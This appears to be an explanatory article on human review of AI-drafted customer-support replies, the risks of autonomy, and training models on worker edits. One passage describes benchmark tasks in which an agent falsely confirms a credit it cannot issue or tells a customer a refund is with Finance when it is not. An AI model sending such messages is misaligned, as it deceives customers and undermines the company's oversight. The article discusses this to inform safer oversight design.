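# Human approval and autonomous replies in AI-handled customer communications

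## From approved drafts to automatic replies

Customer support is the part of a company that answers people who write in about an order, a bill or an account. For years, companies automated some of this work with scripted chatbots, which match a question to a fixed answer, and left the rest to staff. In recent years, many have added large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write a full reply to an email or chat message. Once a company connects such a model to its order and payment software, the system can also cancel an order or issue a refund. A system that can both write to customers and take such actions is an *AI agent*.

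Some companies have a support worker read every AI-written reply before it is sent, while others send replies without review. These systems have also come to do more, and with less human approval. OpenAI's support system began by answering questions, and the company later added refunds, invoices and incident look-ups (OpenAI, 2025). Zendesk, which sells support software, announced in February that its drafting assistant could now run selected actions without a worker's approval (Zendesk, 2026).

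### The path of one message

A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 messages a week about late parcels, returns, refunds and changed addresses. One customer asks to return a pair of headphones and have the refund put on her Mastercard, although she paid with a gift card.

The system first has to establish who is writing and about which order. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a test for conversational AI agents, includes a sample retail policy for this. The AI agent locates the customer's account by email address, or by name and postal code, even if she has already supplied her user ID. Before it changes anything in the database, it lists the details and waits for her explicit "yes". It refuses requests that break the policy, and it transfers her to a person only if it cannot handle the request itself. Passing a case to a person instead of acting is called an *escalation*. The customer's "yes"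 confirms what she wants, but somebody or something else has to check whether the shop owes it to her.

The next step is to find the shop's policy, and Zendesk's *About auto assist* describes how that company's drafting assistant does this. The assistant looks for a matching procedure, which is a set of instructions for one kind of request, and also draws on help-centre articles. If it finds neither, it uses similar cases that workers have solved. The model then proposes a reply, an action, or both, based on this material and the conversation so far, including the staff's internal notes. It proposes only actions that a procedure defines, except that it can also propose marking a case as solved.

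For the headphones, the model might well propose the refund to the Mastercard that the customer asked for. *LedgerAgent* (2026), which presents a method for verifying the actions of AI agents, describes a very similar case. Before the refund runs, ordinary software compares the proposed destination with the payment history on the order. The history shows a gift card and no Mastercard, so the software stops the refund. The model then explains the rule, the customer accepts, and the money goes back to the gift card. The software only has to check whether an item is on a list, so no person or second model has to interpret the conversation. But it catches only violations of rules that somebody has written down, and it can't judge whether the reply answers the customer's question or whether she deserves an exception.

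If the company wants a person to decide such things, the software has to stop and wait. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building AI agents, describes how this works. The software checks each step the model proposes against a list of steps that need review. If the step is on the list, the software saves its place and waits for a *reviewer*, who approves, edits or rejects the proposal. Other steps run immediately.

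Approving a suggested reply takes very little effort. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* describes a product that puts the suggestion in the box where the worker would otherwise type, and the worker approves it with one click. The worker can reword a reply but can only remove an action, not edit it, so if a suggested refund is for the wrong amount, the worker has to dismiss the suggestion and issue the refund by hand. The suggestions stop after three dismissals in one conversation. Everything the worker approves goes out under the worker's own name. The worker cannot always check everything that is sent, because if the suggestion is a prepared template with an attachment, the customer receives the attachment but the worker cannot preview it.

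### Messages and actions

The headphones case involves both a refund and a message about a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, and it puts sending an email in the second group, along with updating a customer record. That grouping is fair, since both change something outside the system, but refunds and messages go wrong in different ways. A refund moves money and leaves an entry in a database, while a message changes what the customer believes and what she may later hold the company to.

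An agent can also send a message without taking the action it describes. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks the AI agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue credits. A confirmation would sound plausible but be false. In another task, the instructions forbid the agent to tell a customer that the company has denied a refund, and direct it to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. A control that inspects only actions would miss both messages, because no action took place. A shop that requires approval for refunds but not for messages therefore has no check on what its agent promises customers.

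The opposite gap exists too. In one task from the same benchmark, two customer accounts look alike, and a reviewer who reads only a polite confirmation cannot tell which one the system is about to change.

OpenAI's guide suggests deciding how much care a step needs by rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also writes it, whether the company can reverse the result, what account permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. Zendesk gives its customers a simpler rule that checking a shipping status may run automatically, while a refund should wait for a worker. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A reviewer's approval makes a mistaken refund less likely, but no easier to recover. Messages are hard to rate on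 this scale because they cost nothing to send and a company can follow one with a correction, but it cannot take back what the customer has already read.

### Three arrangements

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a weak system can run unattended on a narrow task, while a very capable one has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Customer support fits this scheme imperfectly because a customer makes the request and an employee oversees the system. A coarser division based on what the employee does is more useful here.

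Under *draft-and-approve*, no AI draft reaches the customer until a reviewer accepts it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such an assistant on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant showed the worker a written diagnosis of the customer's problem and a written solution. The worker could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and revise it, or ignore it. A reviewer has to judge every proposal, and judging it well requires knowing the customer's question, the policy and the state of the order. Workers on Taobao made these judgments while handling between two and three chats at once.

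In *watched conversations*, the AI replies without approval, but a person is still assigned to the case. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Taobao system that wrote to customers directly. Alibaba gave it only standardised issues, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Each of these chats had a designated worker, who could follow it on a dedicated screen and remained responsible for seeing it through. Since nobody can follow every line of several conversations, an algorithm also tracked the chats and escalated those at higher risk of failure. Workers could also step in on their own judgment, and whoever took over a chat finished it. Meanwhile, the same workers were answering the non-standard chats themselves.

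The worker has to stay vigilant, notice trouble, decide when to step in, and then catch up on the AI agent's conversation with a customer who may already be annoyed. Whatever the agent has told that customer stands until the worker corrects it. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses websites, has a stricter form of oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator has a "watch mode" that requires active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

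In *autonomous handling*, the AI agent sends replies and takes actions without prior approval. People write the policy, set the limits and decide which kinds of request qualify in advance. Afterwards, they handle the escalated cases and, if the company is careful, read a sample of the sent replies. No one has to check any particular message, so if the AI agent is wrong and does not escalate, the customer is the first person who can notice.

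A company can mix these arrangements within one conversation. Webex, another vendor, lets a company mark each action as "moderated", so that a worker must approve it, or "unmoderated", so that it runs without approval. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. However, Zendesk warns that its assistant may run a pre-approved action earlier or later than the procedure specifies, or before the conditions for it are met. This hardly matters for a status check, but it could mean that the assistant issues a refund before the customer has returned the parcel.

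### The T-Tech system

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at T-Tech that moved from human approval towards autonomy. The setting is a bank's Russian-language support chat, where workers use software that combines the chat with guided procedures for tasks such as credit requests, account checks and data updates, and with tabs that list the customer's products.

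The model receives the screen as structured text rather than as an image. The team's hand-written parsers extract the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the open procedure, and general announcements such as incident notices. The system orders these snapshots and the earlier actions by time, and the model predicts the next action from them. The prediction therefore can't reflect information missing from the text, such as a customer's photo of an error screen or an outage that the workers have heard about from colleagues.

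The model can propose four types of action. It can write a message to the customer, navigate by opening a procedure or clicking a control, fill in forms and select options, or manage the session by closing the chat or transferring it to another worker.

Borovkov and colleagues also distinguish between critical and non-critical actions across these types. A *critical action* affects the customer or the company, and their main examples are sending a message and ending the conversation. Opening a screen is non-critical because it changes only what the worker is looking at. A worker who opens the wrong screen can open another without the customer knowing. But a customer may act on a wrong message, and closing a chat too early leaves the customer without help.

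Most steps in a session are non-critical, so separating them from critical steps saves reviewers a lot of clicking. In what the team calls copilot mode, a form of draft-and-approve, the model can carry out non-critical steps by itself and stop for approval at each critical one. A reviewer who rejects a proposal operates the interface by hand until the next critical action, and then the model resumes.

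Whether a step is critical depends on its effect, not the command's name. The team's list puts clicking a control under navigation, but clicking is also among the critical suggestions that workers accept or reject, presumably because some clicks submit something. Non-critical steps can still do harm. If the model opens the wrong procedure, it may base its next message on the wrong rule, and the reviewer then has to read a well-written draft and spot a mistake made several screens earlier.

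After copilot mode, T-Tech added a *critic*, a second model that estimates whether a proposed critical action is correct. The system carries out actions that score above a threshold and leaves the others to a worker. At first, a person still checked the closing step of every session, but later the system completed some sessions with no worker involved. The paper is not quite consistent about this last stage. Its ethics statement requires explicit human approval for sending messages, which fits copilot mode, but in its description of full automation, the system carries out critic-approved critical actions without human approval.

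### What approval costs and what it prevents

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each draft, the shop's 10,000 weekly messages take about 83 hours to review, the working time of two full-time employees. Every customer also waits for the reviewer, including those whose draft was already fine. If 2 in 100 drafts are wrong and the shop drops approval, it will send 200 wrong replies each week, with nothing to distinguish them from the 9,800 right ones. The 30-second review time and the 2% error rate are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

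Approval pays for itself when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time:

$$e \cdot c \cdot L > w \cdot t$$

Here $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ is the *catch rate* (the share of wrong drafts that reviewers notice and correct), $L$ is the average loss from a wrong reply, $w$ is the reviewer's hourly cost and $t$ is the time per check in hours. At $24 an hour, a 30-second check costs 20 cents. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches every one, approval is worth its cost when a wrong reply does more than $10 of damage on average. Reviewers miss some errors, though, and if they catch only half, the threshold rises to $20. A wrong delivery date that prompts a second email probably does less damage than that, while a large refund to the wrong account does more.

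The shop can estimate $e$ fairly easily while reviewers are correcting drafts, since each correction is recorded. Once it stops asking for approval, it no longer gets those records. A new returns policy or a change in the order software could then double the error rate, and the weekly figures would look the same until customers began to complain.

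## What approvals, edits and rejections record

The shop can calculate its error rate $e$ from its correction records only if reviewers change every wrong draft and no others. But reviewers also change drafts that were fine and approve drafts they would have written differently, so the count of corrections can be too high or too low. How far off it is depends on why reviewers approved or changed each draft, which most logs do not record.

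### Approvals without changes

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a paper on training models from user corrections, calls an unchanged draft an "empty edit" and assigns it a cost of zero. That score is accurate if the reviewer read the draft and found nothing wrong, but a reviewer who approved the draft without reading it leaves the same record.

Some reviewers read the draft, disagree mildly and approve it anyway. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit a model's drafts directly, they changed 34 of the 144. One doctor said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign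 of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough.

A company could also log how long each draft stays open. A worker who approves a long reply after one second can't have read it. A long interval is much weaker evidence that the worker did read it, since someone with three chats open may have spent most of that time on the other two. The company would learn more by having a second person reread a sample of approved replies, though each reread takes about as much work as the first review.

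### Reasons for an edit

An edit leaves more evidence, because the log holds both the draft and the text the worker sent. A worker at the shop might correct a delivery date, replace an outdated returns rule, soften a refusal, or swap "Kind regards" for her usual sign-off. Only the first two changes mean the draft was wrong.

In the cataract study, only a minority of changes corrected wrong or ambiguous content. Doctors edited drafts directly in one set-up and told the model what to change in the other. Across both, Sharma and colleagues counted 27 such corrections, 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions and 9 rewordings. If the shop counted every edited draft as an error, its count would include many drafts whose only fault was length.

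The form of an edit does not reliably show what was wrong with the draft either. One draft wrongly told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. One doctor rewrote the sentence to say that surgeons use needles for some steps, while another told the system to remove it. If edits were sorted by form, the same error would appear in two categories, and the removal would look like a cut for length.

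How much a reviewer edits also depends on personal habit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined visit notes that a model drafted and physicians then edited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty explains some of that range, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors. But doctors interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also described trimming wordy drafts and removing informal phrases because a note "shouldn't read like a transcript".

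Even experts find it hard to tell personal edits from generally useful ones. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labels each edit to a medical draft by whether it changes clinical content, whether the model's source material supports it, and whether it reflects a general standard or one clinician's taste. On taste, the model matched the majority view of nurse practitioners for only 13 of 25 edits, and the practitioners themselves agreed unanimously on 16. A company that tries to discard "mere preference" from its records will therefore discard some real corrections too.

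### Facts the model never had

Sometimes a worker adds a fact that wasn't in the model's input. For example, a worker at the shop might phone the warehouse, learn that a parcel leaves tomorrow, and add this to the draft. The log then shows an incomplete draft and a better reply, although no model could have written that reply from the same input.

Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether models could predict the changes users would ask for. With five guesses per case, the best of eight models predicted 57% of requests that added nothing new, but only 18% of requests that added something new. For example, one user asked the assistant to add to an email that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session, which nobody had mentioned before.

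Such additions are common. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 patient visits for which a commercial product had drafted the notes, and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model, which flagged 57% of the notes, and on one researcher, who checked a sample of 20 and upheld the flag in 80% of cases.

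*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in customer support at T-Tech. The study covered 2,760 replies that workers had written about a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. A model split the replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the documents and customer records available to the company's AI system. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete.

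An unsupported claim may still be true. Manual review suggested that workers' own mistakes affected at most about 5% of the inspected examples. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the checking model's flags were correct, and it found 90% of the unsupported claims. If those rates held across all the replies, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 18% rather than 25%.

These gaps often call for a change to the company's documents. In one reply, a worker told a customer that the status of an offer updates within 96 hours. The system's documents did not contain this rule, so an editor added it. Training the model on such a reply without adding the rule could teach it to state facts it cannot check.

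### Edit distance

Companies often want one number for how much a draft needed changing, and a common choice is *edit distance*. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If $y$ is the draft and $y'$ is the text that the worker sent, the cost of the edit is

$$c = \Delta(y, y'),$$

which is zero only when the two are identical. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* counts changes to sub-tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but counting characters is easier to follow.

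Edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, does not measure how serious an error is. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 14 days and a draft says "30 days". A worker corrects the number by replacing two characters, so the distance is 2. In another draft, she changes "Hello." to "Hello and thank you for getting in touch.", which takes 35 insertions. If each draft has 400 characters, the first edit changes 0.5% of the text and the second about 8%, measured against the longer version. Yet a customer who believes the first draft may return an item in the third week and get no refund, while the plain greeting would do no harm.

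Edit distance measures typing fairly well. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses it to measure the editing that a writing assistant should reduce by learning what its user likes. But edit distance leaves out the work of checking a reply. The worker who changed two digits may have spent a minute finding the current returns policy, while the one who rewrote the greeting probably looked nothing up.

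In medical drafts, too, the size of an edit can be a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, editing changed 31.5% of the text of the average AI-written summary, but a separate measure of meaning changed by only 2.4%. Physician-written summaries needed even more editing, at 44.8% of the text, so heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* lists corrections to drug names, dosing frequency and the side of the body, some of which, such as changing "left" to "right", take only a few keystrokes.

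Replacing edit distance with a general measure of meaning would not fully solve this, because such a measure may still rate two replies as similar when they differ only in a number. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) sorts the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes and measures editing by theme. More simply, the shop could count separately any edits to dates, amounts, names or policy conditions. It would still have to read some of the other edits, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a reply's meaning without changing any of those details.

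### Why T-Tech's workers rejected proposals

T-Tech's workers either accepted a proposed critical action or took over. Over one week, Borovkov and colleagues measured the *acceptance rate*, the share of proposals that workers accepted. Workers accepted 91.7% of proposed transfers to a colleague, 86.7% of clicks and 84.8% of proposals to close the chat, but only 50.8% of messages to customers.

The rejections alone do not show that half the messages were wrong. To learn why workers rejected proposals, the team examined 9,370 rejections from four days and sorted them into seven groups by what the model had proposed and what the worker did instead. In 1,899 cases, for example, the model proposed closing the chat and the worker carried on. In 766, the worker edited or softened the proposed message, which the log counted as a rejection. Annotators then read 100 cases from each group, with the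 full context, and wrote down why the worker had probably rejected the proposal. The team projected the results onto all 9,370 rejections.

| Reason for rejection | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The model made an error | 43.2% |
| The proposal was acceptable, but the worker preferred something else or took an optional step | 37.2% |
| The system lacked information or could not do what was needed | 6.9% |
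| Other | 12.7% |

Acceptable proposals failed because workers added a polite phrase, opened a tab for a check that the procedure did not require, or took the steps in a different permitted order. If the 37.2% figure applied to messages alone, which the analysis does not establish, about 69% of the proposed messages would have been acceptable, compared with the 51% that workers accepted.

Some of the model's errors started in the software that assembles its input, which sometimes cut out important messages or earlier actions. Borovkov and colleagues suspect that this could account for up to about 26% of rejections. The worker is still right to reject such a proposal, but the fix belongs in the software.

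A rejection also leaves no record of what the model would have done next, because the worker takes over. If she opens an optional tab and then sends much the same message, the log records a rejection even though the outcome is the same.

Borovkov and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no choice with graded labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" and "missing verification". They also want clearer training for workers on when to accept a proposal and how to handle small changes. Acceptance rates will mean different things at companies that define acceptance differently. At T-Tech a softened message counts as a rejection, while a company that logs edits separately could count it as a success.

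### Airbnb's four questions

Airbnb, the home-rental company, asked its workers for reasons while they were answering customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe the design, in which "agent" means the support worker. When a customer writes, the system retrieves documents and past cases, generates two candidate replies, and shows them in random order. The worker then goes through four steps:

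1. She picks the better reply and marks it as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. She records whether she will use it, and explains why in her own words.
3. She rates how relevant each source behind the reply was.
4. She flags any knowledge that she needed and the system had not supplied, such as a policy or an unwritten practice.

The first two steps separate which draft the worker prefers from whether it is good enough to send, since a worker may prefer one draft and use neither. The source ratings help show whether the model misread the right policy or received the wrong one. In the last step, the worker can say that the missing fact was not in the system, as with the phone call to the warehouse.

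Forty workers who served customers in the United States tried the design on more than 5,000 cases, in a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. Zhao and colleagues report that these workers stayed about as productive as those who did no labelling. That is somewhat surprising, because the median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, and each worker labelled about 11 cases a day, which would take about an hour.

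A human expert and a language model judged the labels by looking for conflicts between the worker's labels and what she had sent to the customer. Agreement on preferences was 0.832 for live labels, compared with 0.635 under Airbnb's older offline process, which used spreadsheets of logged and simulated conversations. Agreement on the relevance of sources rose more, from 0.436 to 0.923.

Live chat leaves no time for all this, so the team also used the same tool on about 2,000 cases to compare labelling during the conversation with labelling afterwards. The table shows percentage agreement. For the timing test, the figures are averages of the human and model checks.

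| Label | Offline process | Live pilot | Timing test: during | Timing test: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 63.5 | 83.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| Adoption | 72.1 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Relevance of sources | 43.6 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| Missing knowledge | – | – | 76.5 | 63.9 |

Immediate labelling clearly helped only with missing knowledge, plausibly because workers later forget which facts they had to look up. Human reviewers' agreement rose from 70.3% to 76.8% and the language model's from 57.6% to 76.1%, so most of the average gain comes from the model's verdicts. Zhao and colleagues recommend flagging missing knowledge at once when deadlines allow, and leaving the other three steps until after the reply.

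In the timing test, even preference labels made during the conversation reached only about 67%, close to the old offline result and far below the pilot's 83%. The paper does not explain the difference, so the advantage of live labelling for preferences is less certain than the headline comparison suggests. The result for source relevance held up in both tests.

Agreement between a worker's label and the reply she sends also measures consistency rather than accuracy. If she prefers a draft with the wrong refund deadline and sends it, her label and reply still match perfectly.

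### Removing poor labels

The conflicts that Zhao and colleagues found are ordinary slips. One worker prefers reply A but sends reply B. Another rejects a draft for its formatting, then uses the same formatting herself. A third advises a customer about cancelling but marks the cancellation policy as irrelevant, and a fourth quotes a refund amount without flagging that the system had not supplied it.

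Before training, Airbnb used a language model to filter out records with such conflicts or with replies that did not follow their instructions. This removed 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The filter improved document retrieval and citations but hardly changed how helpful the replies were. Airbnb did not use the language model to create missing-knowledge labels, because these depend on details of the work that might not be available to it.

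*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb filtered edits to internal case notes, because the team believed some edits reflected personal taste or the needs of a single case. A language model checked each edited note, people reviewed a sample, and a stronger model rewrote the notes that failed. The team then compared the versions before and after editing and kept only pairs with a clear improvement.

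As a result, some of the "corrections" in the final data come from a model instead of the worker who handled the case. The process also discards every pair in which the draft was already as good as the edited version, so the remaining data can't be used to estimate how often drafts are wrong. A company that wants both a training set and an error rate also needs to keep the unfiltered log.

### Removing personal data

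T-Tech removes names, phone numbers and account details from support records before training. Borovkov and colleagues describe software that finds this information with fixed patterns, word lists and trained recognition models, then replaces it with neutral placeholders. When a conversation involves two people, such as a customer and the friend she is asking about, their placeholders have different letters so that the two remain distinguishable. The team deletes the whole field for attachments, contracts and images.

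Stoianov and colleagues instead replace real details with invented ones, which hides the originals but keeps the data consistent. This consistency matters when a model has to check whether the name in a reply matches the name in a record.

Deleting whole fields protects customers best but makes some edits impossible to interpret. If a customer sends a photo of a cracked headphone band and the worker changes "we need more information" to "we will replace them", the cleaned log contains the change but not the photo that justified it. Masking works only on details that the software recognises, and Borovkov and colleagues do not report how many it misses. Airbnb's second step increases the risk of missed details, because a worker who explains in her own words why she rejected a draft may well mention the customer by name.

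## How models are trained on human corrections

Once a company has cleaned its correction records, it can use them to train the model that writes the drafts. Suppose the shop's model drafts this reply to the customer with the headphones: "We have refunded $80 to your Mastercard. The money will arrive within three days." She paid with a gift card, so the worker replaces "Mastercard" with "gift card" and sends the email. The log now contains the model's input (the conversation, the order and the returns policy), the draft, and the email the customer received.

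In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues show that a single record of an AI draft and the worker's edited email supports three kinds of training. The model can learn to imitate the edited email, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing.

### Three training objectives

Let $x$ be the model's input, and let $y$ and $y'$ again be the draft and the worker's version. A language model $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible reply, and $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that it would write exactly the worker's version. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

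*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes the workers' emails more probable. Over $n$ records, it looks for the model that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

The draft $y$ does not appear in this formula, so the model learns the same thing from an edited email as from one the worker wrote from scratch.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses both texts. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the model from before training. For any reply $z$, the ratio

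$$r(z)=\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$$

measures how much more probable that reply has become since then. DPO maximises the average, over all records, of

$$\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\log r(y')-\beta\log r(y)\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0)=0.5$. With a larger constant $\beta$, the model has to change less to score well. With $\beta=1$, doubling the probability of the worker's email and halving that of the draft raises $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The score depends only on how the email's probability changes relative to the draft's, so it can rise even when both texts become less probable, provided the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

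The third method uses the edit distance $c$. Counted in words, the worker made two changes to a 14-word draft, so the cost is about 0.14. A second model $f$ first learns to predict the cost of any draft by minimising the squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2.$$

The writing model then practises on the logged inputs, and training rewards drafts with a low predicted cost:

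$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x,y)+\beta\log r(y)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those inputs and the model's own drafts, and the second term penalizes drifting from the original model. In their analysis, Misra and colleagues use a cautious version of $f$ that gives each draft the highest cost consistent with the log, because a draft unlike any the workers had seen might otherwise be assigned a low cost by accident. This version is impractical to compute for a large model, and they did not test the cost method in their experiments.

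The methods also differ in how they use a draft that the worker approved unchanged. SFT trains the model to imitate it, and the cost method records a zero. With DPO, the model learns nothing from it, because the draft and the approved text are identical and their terms cancel.

### When workers fix only part of a draft

Suppose gift-card refunds take five days, and the worker changed "Mastercard" to "gift card" but overlooked "three days". SFT would train the model to repeat the wrong deadline. In DPO, the deadline appears in both the draft and the corrected reply, so its effect largely cancels, and the model mainly learns to prefer "gift card" to "Mastercard".

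Misra and colleagues analyse this difference mathematically. They assume that users tend to move drafts towards an ideal reply, and that the chance of a user reaching it in a single edit is always at least some positive number $\gamma$. They prove that one round of editing reduces the distance between the model's replies and the ideal ones to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous value. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the distance remains.

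A model that imitates the edited texts inherits whatever distance is left. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee for SFT includes a remaining shortfall of the order of

$$(1-\gamma)\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the original model's replies and the ideal ones. SFT therefore works well if workers fix nearly everything or if the drafts were already good.

The guarantee for DPO has no such remainder, so partial edits do less harm. But the logged pairs have to cover the kinds of reply the trained model might write, or the amount of data needed grows quickly. Learning from cost needs the least data when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already writes good replies fairly often.

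The guarantees for SFT and DPO hold only if edits tend to improve the draft. When a worker swaps one acceptable sign-off for another, both methods train the model to use the new one, and DPO also trains it to rank the original lower, even though neither is better.

### An experiment with simulated editors

To test the analysis, Misra and colleagues had one language model write emails and summaries and another edit them. The editor had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of source text, such as "structured" and "respectful". A strong editor revised every draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak editor applied only some of the preferences each time. The team trained models on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries. Each model then wrote 200 new texts for a strong editor. The table shows the average number of word changes divided by the length of the draft.

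| Method | Emails, strong editor's data | Emails, weak editor's data | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| SFT | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.538 | 0.930 |
| DPO | 0.337 | 0.337 | 1.079 | 0.827 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.209 | 0.359 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.277 | 0.440 |

For emails, DPO reduced editing by about a third with either kind of data. SFT did worse, especially with the weak editor's data, as the analysis implies. This weakness was much clearer for summaries, where SFT on partial edits was barely better than no training.

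DPO was not reliable either. With the strong editor's summaries, it produced drafts that needed more editing than those of the untrained model. Misra and colleagues noticed that their DPO models tended to repeat text up to the length limit, and trimmed the repetitions before measuring.

Since no method won everywhere, they also tried choosing among the trained models during use. For request number $t$, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

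$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}.$$

$N$ is how often the system has used that model, $C$ is the total amount of editing its drafts have needed, and $\alpha$ sets how much the system explores. The first term is the average amount of editing per draft so far. The second term lowers that average, and lowers it more for models the system has rarely tried, so the system tries a model again after one unlucky draft.

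Across the four settings, this approach was never more than 0.16 worse than the best method. Combining the SFT and DPO objectives gave about the same largest gap, compared with 0.58 for SFT alone and 0.87 for DPO alone. However, the system has to keep trying the worse models to choose among them, which hurts its results. For emails with strong editors, it did no better than SFT and clearly worse than DPO. At a real company, workers would have to correct the worse models' drafts.

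All of the hidden preferences concerned style and format, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to stop refunding the wrong card.

### T-Tech's corrections

At T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues trained a model to predict support workers' actions as well as their messages. They started with supervised fine-tuning on logs of workers using the support software. They then added corrections from one week of copilot use, in which a worker had rejected the model's proposal and done something else. They measured how often each model's prediction matched the worker's action, both on ordinary logged steps and on 2,500 cases in which workers had rejected a proposal.

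| Logged steps | Corrections | Match on ordinary steps | Match on rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to the full log raised the match on rejected cases by almost 11 points and barely lowered it on ordinary steps. The old logs still mattered, since the model got worse at both with only 40,000 logged steps. A mix of 100,000 logged steps and 10,000 corrections scored only 59.10% on ordinary steps, about 10 points below the mix with twice as many corrections. The paper doesn't explain this gap, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

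Even the best mix failed to match the worker in about three-quarters of the rejected cases. Many of the rejected proposals had been acceptable, however, so a mismatch was not necessarily an error.

The team also turned the rejections into pairs for DPO, with the worker's action as the preferred one. Accuracy fell from 76.03% to 69.97%, and a related method, anchored preference optimization, reduced it to 68.73%. Borovkov and colleagues suggest three causes:

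- The pairs came only from cases where a worker had stepped in, so training neglected routine work.
- Many pairs recorded a worker's taste.
- The same kinds of pair recurred, such as a worker clicking a control where the model had proposed a message. The model could score well by clicking more often in general, without learning when a click was right.

The first cause has more to do with the choice of data than with DPO itself. The successful SFT run mixed corrections with ordinary logs, while the DPO pairs came only from rejections, so the comparison does not show which objective is better when both use comparable data.

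DPO has worked in another deployed support system. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes software that searches a collection of answered questions, ranks the results and passes them to a language model for the final decision. Training the language model with DPO, while leaving the ranking model unchanged, raised accuracy to 90.5% of test sessions. DPO may have helped because choosing an answer from a few retrieved entries is a narrower task than operating a bank's software over many steps.

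### Small batches of corrections

A business that collects a few hundred corrections a week may want to train on them immediately. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers took a model that already handled customer conversations and compared three ways of training it on 280 corrected decisions. A stronger language model had written the corrections, but the comparison is also relevant to human corrections because all three methods used the same set.

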